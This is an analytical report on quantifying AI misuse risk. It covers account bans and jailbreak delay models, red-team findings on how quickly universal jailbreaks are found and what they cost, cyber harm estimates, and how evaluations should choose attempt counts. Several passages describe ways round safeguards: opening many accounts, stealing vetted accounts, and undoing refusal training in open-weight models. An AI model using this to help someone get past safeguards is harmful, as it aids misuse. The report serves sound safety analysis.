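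Finally, fraud does its damage through many separate losses, which gives the authorities time to measure it and step in. Since 2024, an FBI programme has warned more than 8,000 people while they were being defrauded through cryptocurrency investments, and HSToday reports that this reduced losses by more than $500 million. The authorities would soon learn from complaints if their estimate of fraud's success rate were 20 times too low, but they might not notice an equally bad estimate for a catastrophic attack until the first one succeeded.

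## How safeguards and account bans change the number of useful attempts

Fraud takes many attempts, which gives the authorities time to step in. AI developers may also have time to step in when someone needs many requests to get past a model's safeguards. Developers don't have to stop every request if each one takes time or risks getting the account banned.

### The chance of succeeding before a ban

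Suppose an attempt is one request and the model's reply. Each attempt has a chance p of producing harmful help, and each failure has a chance q of getting the account banned. After a failure without a ban, the account's chance of ever succeeding is the same as it was at the start, so that chance is s = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)s. Solving for s gives p / (p + (1 − p)q), the formula used earlier for an intruder who risks alerting the defenders.

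If p is 0.1% and q is 5%, s is about 2%. The account lasts for about 20 attempts on average. A user who never got banned could keep trying until something worked. But someone who can open 50 accounts, each with an independent 2% chance, has about a 63% chance of succeeding with at least one. Identity checks reduce this chance by limiting how many accounts one person can open. With a limit of two, it would be just under 4%.

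Identity checks don't limit the number of people, though. If fifty people each use one account, the chance that at least one succeeds is also 63%. If 1,000 people tried, about 20 would succeed.

Bans work better against projects that need many answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assumes that someone trying to build a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over several steps, so OpenAI worries less about a single reply that slips past one layer of protection. Suppose a user needs 20 answers, 10% of requests succeed, and q is still 5%. The chance of getting all 20 from one account is about 0.06%. But users keep the answers they already have after a ban, so someone who can keep opening accounts would get all 20 after about nine bans on average.

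Developers can't ban everyone who looks suspicious without also banning innocent users. At ChatGPT's scale, a rule that wrongly banned one user in 100,000 would shut out about 12,000 people, and strict identity checks would make it harder for them to return. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a milder response, in which the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that seem risky. In the first example, suppose each failure had a 5% chance of triggering this response instead of a ban, and the response cut p tenfold. About 98% of persistent users would trigger it before succeeding, and they would then need 10,000 more attempts on average.

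Developers can also reserve some kinds of help for people they have vetted. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests for demonstration exploits under its standard settings and 92% under the settings for approved defenders. This gap gives attackers a reason to steal approved accounts, and OpenAI includes compromised trusted users among the threats it plans for.

### Turning delay into an estimate of harm

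Shah and colleagues note that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to relate the two in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They measure how much time safeguards add for a would-be attacker, then ask how many people would still persist long enough to succeed. They define an attempt as a real-world plot on which a novice spends more than two weeks, and a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

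The developer asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that such a person would probably make. Paid red-teamers try to get them answered, and the developer records how many requests each red-teamer gets answered over time. Banning the red-teamers would interrupt the test, so the developer adds a time penalty whenever a ban would have occurred. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. In the first example above, a person is banned about 50 times for each success, on average. If replacing an account took ten hours, the bans would add about 500 hours per success.

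The calculation then needs these inputs:

- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- f(t) is the probability density of the time that people are willing to invest.
- p_none(t) is the chance of success after investing time t without the AI assistant.
- p_pre(t) is the same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards.
- Q is the number of hazardous requests a novice makes per unit of time without safeguards.
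- E(r) is the total time lost to safeguards in getting r requests answered.

The expected damage per year without the assistant, and with the protected assistant, is:

R_none = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The uplift is R_post − R_none. (The paper prints the first equation with p_pre in place of p_none. This must be a slip, because it would make the uplift negative whenever safeguards worked.) The remaining curve, p_post, comes from shifting p_pre to the right:

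p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, making r requests at a rate of Q takes time r/Q. Safeguards add E(r) to the time needed for the same progress. This added time varies from person to person, so a full calculation averages over it.

An invented example with a fixed E(r) has 40 attempts a year, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. The chance of success after t months is 0.1% × t² with an unprotected assistant and a fortieth of that without AI. Safeguards waste three of every four months, so a year of work achieves three months' progress.

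| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with protected AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0.0025% | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| 4 months | 25% | 0.04% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 5% | 0.36% | 14.4% | 0.9% |
| **Expected damage per year** | | $12 million | $476 million | $30 million |

Safeguards reduce the uplift from $464 million to $18 million a year. They make the work four times slower, which cuts expected damage by a factor of 16 because the chance of success grows with the square of the time spent. If it grew in proportion to time, the damage would fall only by a factor of 4. The most patient 5% of people account for 60% of the damage, so the estimate depends heavily on how long a few determined people would persist.

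The effect of safeguards also depends on whether the delay recurs. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. Suppose finding one takes two months, after which the safeguards cause no further delay. People who spend one month on an attempt get nothing from the model, but those who spend a year lose only two months and have a 10% chance of success. Expected damage is then about $240 million, eight times as much as when the safeguards slow down every request.

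Quick patching can delay users repeatedly by making them find new jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' example updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly detected jailbreaks. If a novice can use only three answers a day, each jailbreak may provide just three before it stops working, so a project that needs 60 answers would take 20 jailbreaks. Patching has this effect only if the developer detects the jailbreaks, and finding a variation may be much quicker than finding the first one.

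### How long current safeguards hold

Expert testers have usually needed only hours to get past a model's safeguards. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by late 2025. For requests about biological misuse, testers got past one model's safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known method. They needed more than seven hours and a new method for another model released six months later.

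In 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours for what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

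The time needed to defeat safeguards can vary greatly even for one model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, describes a model whose safeguards took about five hours to defeat for biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. He calls time a "pretty rough metric".

The uplift model can't use these hours directly, because experts work faster than novices. If a novice took 50 times as long as an expert who needed seven hours, the search would take 350 hours, or about two months of full-time work, which is the one-off delay in the example above. If the novice took only five times as long, the delay would be about a week and expected damage would be about $430 million, not much less than with no safeguards. The delay therefore depends as much on this multiplier as on the measured hours, and the multiplier is much harder to measure.

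Another approach is to measure the cost in dollars. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reports its automated test of four models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
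| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |

The cost estimates are for an attacker with FAR.AI's tools but little expertise. A skilled attacker could find more jailbreaks, about ten times as many for some models. The novice that Clymer and colleagues consider could still afford $14,000.

GPT-6 Astra's safeguards may be harder to defeat. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though they could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them. OpenAI's own automated searches found some jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. Those searches had an advantage over outsiders because they had access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours an expert would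 need, so these results can't be compared directly with the six hours for GPT-5.5.

### Testing the model's assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their uplift model. They accept that some are false but believe developers can make all of them conservative, so that any errors overestimate the risk. Some assumptions are easier to make conservative than others.

The first assumption is that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. This is more plausible for biology than for hacking. In a supervised test, GPT-6 Astra took 41 hours to find unknown flaws in a browser and turn them into a working attack on its official release. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

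The calculation also assumes that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. If a model made each successful attack more damaging, D would need to be higher with AI than without it.

Another assumption is that people make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. Real users may instead focus on questions the model will answer and look up the rest elsewhere, so safeguards would delay them less than calculated. The test partly compensates for this by letting red-teamers start with the requests they find easiest.

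The model also assumes that people have a fixed number of requests to make each day and gain nothing from making more. But someone who finds a universal jailbreak could collect months' worth of answers before the developer patches it. Stockpiling answers is less useful when the questions depend on the results of earlier experiments.

The assumption that a fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly over time, is harder to make conservative. A well-publicised jailbreak might attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and doubling the attempts would double the expected damage. A developer could allow for this by using the highest plausible number, but estimates of how many people would try can differ by several orders of magnitude.

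Finally, the model treats attempts as independent. If the success rates are right, this assumption doesn't change the expected damage, but it changes how the damage is spread across years. Sharing between people can also make the success rates wrong.

### When one discovery serves everyone

Suppose 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance per year of finding a universal jailbreak. If they keep their discoveries to themselves, on average one person a year will have a jailbreak. If whoever finds one posts it online, there is a 63% chance that all 1,000 will have it, so the average number of people with a jailbreak rises to about 630. Testing how long one person takes to find a jailbreak would not measure this effect of sharing.

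Sharing jailbreaks also concentrates successes in particular years. Suppose people make 100 real-world attempts a year. In nine years out of ten, the safeguards hold and 0.1% of attempts succeed, but in one year out of ten, a jailbreak spreads and 5% succeed. The average is 0.59 successes a year overall, but five in a year when a jailbreak spreads. Five or more successes would occur in about one year in 18. If each attempt instead had an independent 0.59% chance of success, that would happen in about one year in 3,000.

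Past experience can therefore make the risk look lower than it is. In this example, there is a 35% chance that ten years will include no bad year, and an estimate based on a typical run of good years would be about one-sixth of the true average risk.

Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release to catch shared jailbreaks early. They would let red-teamers search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, and would pay outsiders to report them. They also simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. People already working on a plot keep their progress and continue as fast as they would with an unprotected model. In the simulation, the yearly risk takes three months to exceed the developer's threshold, because people still need time to complete their plots. A developer would therefore be quick enough if it noticed the problem within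 two months and then fixed it or restricted access within one more month.

The three-month figure depends on the example's inputs. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts, which could make the simulated risk rise too late. However, the published pseudo-code seems to double-count progress made before the jailbreak, which would make the risk rise too soon.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government barred non-US citizens from using it three days later because of a single cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic couldn't separate users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone. It addressed the jailbreak and restored access on July 1, 19 days after the ban. This was faster than the one-month response in the simulation, but everyone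 lost access in the meantime.

### Models that anyone can download

Developers can't respond in this way once they have released an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers. There is no account to ban, so q is zero and users can make as many attempts as they can afford, though they usually don't need many. The AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can cheaply undo a model's training to refuse, and that users can switch off any separate monitoring. The developer can't patch copies that people already have. In the uplift model, E(r) shrinks to a small one-off amount, and p_post is almost the same as p_pre.

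Hosted models have been more capable than open-weight ones, but the gap is narrowing. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Safeguards on the best hosted models may therefore only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", which defenders can use to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software.

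Uplift also depends on which other models are available. As FAR.AI points out, someone refused by one model will probably try others. If an open-weight model were as capable as the unprotected assistant in the invented example, expected damage could be $476 million a year however well a developer protected its own hosted model. The hosted model's uplift would be close to zero compared with a world that already had the open-weight model. Several developers could each correctly report negligible uplift on this basis while the total risk remained high.

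Leaving harmful material out of the training data is one safeguard that can still work after people download a model. The AI Security Institute cites early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning some harmful skills while letting it keep useful ones, but it is unclear how precise or effective the method would be in practice.

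## Estimating harm per year

SaferAI's ransomware scenario, with 128 successful attacks and roughly $100 million of damage a year, assumes that AI gives criminals no real help. To estimate what AI adds, Murray and colleagues judged how it would change every input for nine kinds of cyberattack. Unlike Clymer and colleagues, they leave out safeguards and assume that attackers have full use of the model. They suggest adding a factor for attackers' chance of getting that access as safeguards improve.

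### From test scores to dollars

The nine scenarios range from an amateur who redirects invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapons designs. The others cover data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity suppliers. For each scenario, Murray and colleagues estimate the four factors of the basic identity, first without AI and then with it.

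They break the probability of success into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods by purpose. A step counts only if failing at it would ruin the attack. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps worked, so for three steps:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)

These are the estimates for ransomware against a small or medium-sized company, without AI:

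| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Finding valuable systems and data | 85% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Keeping control of infected machines | 90% |
| Taking the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting the victim's files | 80% |
| All nine steps | 6.4% |

Each step has at least a 50% chance of success, but only about one attack in 16 gets through all nine. Improvements also multiply. If AI made every step succeed a tenth more often (66% instead of 60%, and so on), the overall success rate would more than double, to 15%.

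Murray and colleagues tied each input to a set of test tasks, either Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, or BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how many gangs would attack, or how often a step would succeed, if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and all easier ones. Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions for the ransomware scenario. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed and revised their answers.

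Each expert had to make 50 of these estimates for a single scenario, one for each of ten inputs at each of five levels of AI ability. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues therefore used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the roles of five security specialists. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert, draws a value for every input from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible totals.

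The connection between test tasks and inputs is often weak. The size of a ransom depends mostly on the victim, and Murray and colleagues concede that it probably has little to do with either benchmark. They still tie it to Cybench because some of Cybench's tasks involve cryptography. The scores are also out of date. The late-2025 estimates assume an AI that solves 55% of Cybench, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93%.

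### How uncertainty compounds

For the ransomware scenario with late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' answers produced these ranges:

| Quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 3.7 | 12 | 58 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Probability of success | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.84 million |
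| Total damage per year, including ransoms | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |

The most likely total, $103 million, is almost the same as the $102 million that Murray and colleagues calculated without AI. The similarity doesn't mean AI adds nothing, because they got the $102 million by multiplying best guesses, whereas the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution.

These methods can give very different results. Multiplying the most likely values for the nine steps with AI gives a success rate of 11%, but the most likely success rate in the simulation is 1.6%. The simulated rate is lower because a step with a best guess of 60% could be as low as 10% but can't be much above 90%, and one very low value makes the whole product small.

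The 95th percentile is about 16 times the 5th for the number of gangs, 8 times for attacks per gang, 34 times for the probability of success and 7 times for the recovery cost. If all four inputs were at their 5th percentiles together or their 95th percentiles together, the total would span a factor of about 29,000. Independent errors partly cancel, so the actual range is narrower. Squaring the logarithm of each factor, adding the squares and taking the square root gives the logarithm of the combined range, which is about 200-fold. That matches the simulation's range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion.

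The simulation describes uncertainty about the average yearly damage, with a 5% chance that this average is above $1.75 billion. If it is, most years could be that bad. The 5% does not mean that one year in 20 will bring more than $1.75 billion of damage.

Uncertainty also raises the mean above the central estimate. Suppose multiplying four best guesses gives $100 million a year. If each factor's true value is equally likely to be a third of the guess, the guess itself, or three times the guess, and the errors are independent, the mean is about $435 million a year.

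| True yearly damage | Chance | Share of expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| $8.1 billion | 1% | 23% |
| $2.7 billion | 5% | 31% |
| $900 million | 12% | 26% |
| $300 million | 20% | 14% |
| $100 million | 23% | 5% |
| Less than $100 million | 38% | 2% |

The median is still $100 million, but the mean is $435 million. Damage of $900 million or more has a 19% chance of occurring and accounts for 79% of the expected damage. If the four guesses were always too high or too low together, the mean would be about $2.7 billion. Multiplying medians could therefore greatly underestimate expected harm, even if every median is right.

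### What the nine models show

Late-2025 AI raised the average estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing. The estimates fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. One explanation, from the simulated experts' output, is that AI tools might slow skilled attackers down, but Murray and colleagues also suspect a statistical cause. The simulated experts sometimes gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than those in the original estimates without AI, which lowers the mean. In the example above, removing the uncertainty from just one factor would cut the mean from $435 million to about $301 million without changing any best guess.

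No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios. Murray and colleagues measure each factor's share of an increase by comparing the logarithms of the factors' proportional changes. If the number of attacks and the success rate both rise by half, for instance, each accounts for half of the 2.25-fold increase. Attempts per attacker never made the largest contribution. The simulated experts' reasons were that extra attacks would attract the police and that attackers lacked the infrastructure for many more. This is some evidence that cheap attempts don't always lead to many more attacks, but it comes mostly from one AI model.

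In the ransomware scenario, the human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. That is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no such limit. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, the experts' disagreement grew for quantities but not for probabilities.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. The estimates for the eight scenarios without human experts may therefore understate the damage AI adds. The human experts' distribution was so lopsided that at least three-quarters of the simulated totals were below its mean.

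### Volume, success and severity

Anterola and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to cybercrime as a whole. For each route to harm, they calculate:

added harm = N_AI × P_AI × h_AI − N_0 × P_0 × h_0

N is the number of attacks per year, P is the probability that an attack succeeds, and h is the harm per successful attack. Each has a value with AI and a value without it. In the main calculation, AI increases the number of attacks and makes low- and medium-skilled attackers more likely to succeed, but doesn't change the harm per successful attack.

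Public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add an estimated $67.9 billion of harm a year. About $49.7 billion of this comes from the two least skilled groups of attackers, through crimes such as phishing and invoice fraud. Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs themselves, setting the figures for ten routes so that the total would match an outside estimate of $500 billion for all cybercrime. For phishing, they start with 80 million attacks a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which gives $80 billion. They acknowledge that the large share from unskilled crime is therefore an assumption.

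The $500 billion is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added harm scales with this figure, so that uncertainty alone would put it between about $14 billion and $136 billion.

The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of AI. If this cancelled half the added harm from the two least skilled groups, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If it cancelled all of that harm, about $18 billion from more skilled attackers would remain. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the harm from public access would exceed their $1 billion reference point even then. They take the $1 billion from a California law, which applies it to damage from a single incident. Their total adds up the damage from a year's crimes, most of them far smaller, so exceeding $1 billion doesn't imply that any one attack would be a catastrophe.

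### Many small losses or one disaster

For crimes such as fraud and ransomware, the expected total is also a good forecast for a typical year. If an average of 128 attacks succeed per year, and attacks succeed or fail independently of each other, about 95% of years will have between 106 and 150 successes.

A 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster has about the same expected harm as those 128 attacks. But 99 years out of 100 would pass with no damage, so the expected total is a poor forecast for any single year.

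Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, study a threat of this kind. A worm is a program that spreads between computers by itself, and the worms they consider also encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. They estimate that in 2017 the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion of damage and the NotPetya worm about $10 billion. Slightly different versions could have caused around $100 billion. WannaCry, for instance, contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours.

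Halstead and Righetti estimate harm per year by multiplying attackers' ability, their willingness to release a worm and the damage it would cause. Ability depends mainly on having an "elite exploit", their term for one that can take control of widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. Their best evidence for this bottleneck is that someone leaked such exploits from the US National Security Agency in April 2017, and both worms used them within two months.

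Individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, when it was easier, which is evidence that some were willing to cause this kind of harm. States have carried out the recent major attacks, so the 2017 attacks are weaker evidence of what individuals would do with the same tools.

Halstead and Righetti then imagine an AI without safeguards that anyone can download, and that lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. In their model, this would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, with 17 to 21 people answering in each round. With the AI, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and median expected damage rose two- to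 fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

When the probability of at least one worm triples, the expected number of worms can more than triple, because the probability can't exceed 100%. If worms arrive independently, for example, an increase in the probability from 30% to 90% corresponds to a more than sixfold increase in the expected number.

The expected damage also depends heavily on the rarest, worst cases. Suppose 90% of worms cause $1 billion of damage, 9% cause $10 billion and 1% cause $100 billion. The median worm causes $1 billion, but the mean is $2.8 billion, and the worst 1% of worms account for more than a third of it. If 3% of worms caused $100 billion and 88% caused $1 billion, the mean would rise to about $4.8 billion. A handful of past worms is too little data to tell which percentages are right. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling such extreme losses separately.

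The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, before the release of Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to reach the imagined level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They find it hard to rule out that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would already qualify if people could download it without safeguards.

### Asking for the parts or the total

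Some critics of models like SaferAI's would ask experts to estimate the yearly damage directly instead of multiplying factors. Their main objection is that the factors affect one another. Each gang in the ransomware scenario collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms and pays a fifth of that to its ransomware supplier. Murray and colleagues think $100,000 a month could plausibly cover a ten-person gang's other costs, which would leave a profit of about $0.5 million a year.

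If AI raised the success rate by 50%, from 6.4% to 9.6%, profit would be 2.7 times as high, at about $1.3 million. New gangs would probably join in, and damage would then rise by much more than the 50% calculated with a fixed number of gangs.

Other factors would limit the damage. Companies that lost more money would spend more on defence, and gangs would run out of easy targets, much as bank fraudsters run short of money mules. If losses grew large enough, governments might intervene. An expert who estimates the total directly can account for these effects, at least roughly, while a product of separate estimates includes only the effects the modeller has built in.

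The critics are also wary of agreement on narrow questions. If experts agree on every input but not on the total, they must disagree about how the inputs combine or about something the model leaves out. Using the organisers' model to calculate the total would hide that disagreement.

Supporters of separate estimates reply that narrow questions are easier to reason about, and that experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing each input lets other experts identify exactly where they disagree. A total alone wouldn't show whether AI was creating more attackers or making existing ones more successful, which matters when deciding how to respond. Supporters accept that treating the inputs as fixed and independent is a serious weakness, but they doubt that experts can work out all the interactions in their heads.

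The critics are right that fixed inputs could give a badly wrong total, especially for crimes that quickly attract new attackers. But separate estimates still help modellers find the error. Modellers could also make the number of gangs depend on profit, though they would then need to estimate how strongly that number responds to profit.

Halstead and Righetti used both methods and got similar orders of magnitude. Their respondents broadly agreed on the size of the total risk but disagreed about some inputs, particularly states' willingness to release worms and the abilities of mid-level attackers. The critics worry about the reverse pattern. The agreement only modestly supports the total, because all the respondents had read an earlier version of the report and their different errors on the inputs may have cancelled out.

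The best test of either method is to compare its estimates with real losses. Murray and colleagues did this roughly for their estimates of harm without AI. Their ten gangs, with about 100 members in all, collect roughly $20 million in ransoms a year. At the same rate per person, the roughly 3,000 people they assume carry out ransomware attacks would collect about $600 million. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company they cite, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. That is reasonably close, but the check covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the damage in their scenario.

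In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues propose a similar test for AI's effect. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses hardly change, analysts should review the model. A year or two of data might be enough to test a model of ransomware, but a decade might not be enough for worms, because the chance of ten years without a major worm is 60% if the yearly risk is 5% and 95% if it is 0.5%.

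## What an evaluation should measure and report

A pass@5 score describes someone who gets five tries. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic reported pass@5 for some of its tests of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Five may be about right for someone who has to test each answer in a laboratory, but it is far too few for someone who can leave a hacking agent running overnight. Testers should therefore set k, the number of tries, according to how many the actor they are worried about could make.

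### Choosing k

One limit on the number of attempts, k, is the actor's budget divided by the full cost of an attempt, including the cost of checking the result. If the actor has $1,000, each agent run costs $4, and a reliable automatic check costs almost nothing, k is 250. If an expert has to check every result for $200 instead, each attempt costs $204 and the actor can afford only four.

A cheap way to discard bad results would recover some of the lost attempts. If the actor could discard nine in ten results for free without losing any successes, the average attempt would cost $24 and k would be about 41.

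Time can also limit k. If each run takes four hours, 250 runs in a row take about six weeks, but someone who can do ten at once needs only about four days.

The risk of getting caught stops some actors early and others late, so no single k represents it. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and q the chance that a failed attempt gets the actor caught. A further attempt takes place only if all the earlier ones failed without detection, so the chance of success within k attempts is:

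p × (1 − r^k) / (1 − r), where r = (1 − p)(1 − q)

The table gives the actor's chance of success if 1% of runs succeed.

| Case | Attempts the actor can afford | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, almost free check | 250 | 92% |
| $200 check on every result | 4 | 4% |
| $200 check on one result in ten | About 41 | 34% |
| Almost free check, 1% chance of getting caught per failure | 250 | 50% |

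In the last case, an unlimited budget would raise the chance by less than half a percentage point.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction. In some cyber threats, a model "may be able to attempt a task many times", while in others, such as an attack on a closely monitored target, it may need to be accurate every time.

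Budgets differ widely between actors. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' example has less than $30,000, enough for up to 7,500 runs at $4 each. The attacker in Magic's policy has $1 million of computing, enough for 250,000 runs at the same price. To cover both, a tester needs results for a range of values of k.

Each k should cover one actor's attempts, not everyone's. If 100 people each have the budget and the free check in the first row, about 92 of them will succeed on average. Setting k to their combined 25,000 attempts would give the chance of at least one success, which is close to 100% but doesn't show how many people would succeed.

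### What to report

A report should plot success against both the number of attempts and the money spent. The two curves can differ because an attacker can spend money improving each attempt instead of making more attempts. Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes Princeton research that compared several ways of spending a small computing budget, including retries, longer runs and prompts revised after each failure. An attacker using one high-end chip for eight hours, at a cost of less than $36, could raise an agent's success rate on hacking-competition tasks by more than 40% over the baseline. Revising prompts showed the most potential. The actor with $1,000 could buy about 28 times as much computing, so a test that stopped at $36 would be a poor guide to what that actor could do.

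The Princeton group also found that the gains depended on whether an agent's earlier actions left lasting effects. When they do, a second attempt starts from a different position than the first, so the usual formula for pass@k doesn't apply. Wei recommends assessing such cases separately.

Results for individual tasks matter too, because an average can hide a few easy tasks among many impossible ones. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) show how a statistical model can estimate the difficulty of each test item and separate the sources of variation in the scores.

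For each unsolved task, the report should state how much the tester spent. Matching the actor's budget isn't enough to show that the actor would probably fail. If 250 runs all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate per run is still about 1.2%. At that rate, an actor who could afford 250 runs would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that the actor's chance is below 10%, the tester would need about 7,100 runs without a success. For a single task, these would cost about $28,400, or 28 times the actor's budget.

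An evaluation should also report what verifier the tester used, how often it was wrong, and whether an actor would have anything as good. A test that automatically confirms every success may match the first row of the table when the real threat matches the second.

Knowing how many set-ups the tester tried helps readers allow for luck in choosing the best one and judge whether the tester stopped too soon. If the tenth set-up doubled the previous best score, an eleventh might well improve on it. In a 2024 review that it still publishes alongside its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, which means making several attempts and keeping the best. It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

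### What official guidance asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenarios they consider. This arguably requires them to base k on the number of attempts the actor could make, since someone who can try 250 times can get more out of a model than a tester who tries once. But the appendix on elicitation doesn't specify a number of attempts. The Code does call for enough computing power for "re-runs", but apparently to make measurements more reliable rather than to represent an attacker's retries.

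The Code refers more directly to the number of actors, listing "the potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" among possible sources of risk. Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can use a label such as "moderate", which doesn't require a figure for how many people would try.

Signatories to the Code must report how they elicited and scored the model, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 1% of runs succeed, five random runs will include no success 95% of the time. Signatories must also supply any particular runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk, which partly makes up for this.

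The Code describes in detail one type of attacker who might steal a model: the equivalent of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A similar description of misuse actors would let testers calculate k from those actors' resources.

NIST's draft addresses more of the factors needed to choose k. Besides distinguishing threats that allow many attempts, it asks developers to consider "the number of malicious actors that may exist". It also asks them to interpret results with allowance for attackers who could put more effort or money into a model than the testers did. For cyber evaluations, it suggests recording or controlling the cost, partly to approximate what an attacker would pay. The document is a second public draft from January 2025, and no final version seems to have followed.

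Newer guidance is narrower. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published best-practice guidance that leaves out the interpretation of results, red-teaming and tests of agents, the areas where the choice of k matters most. NIST has also drafted guidance on automated benchmarks, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to consider how reliably agents perform.

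### What company frameworks ask for

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 8, 2026) has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns a "well-resourced team", such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. These descriptions are specific enough to suggest a budget, but neither threshold specifies how many actors there are or how many attempts they make.

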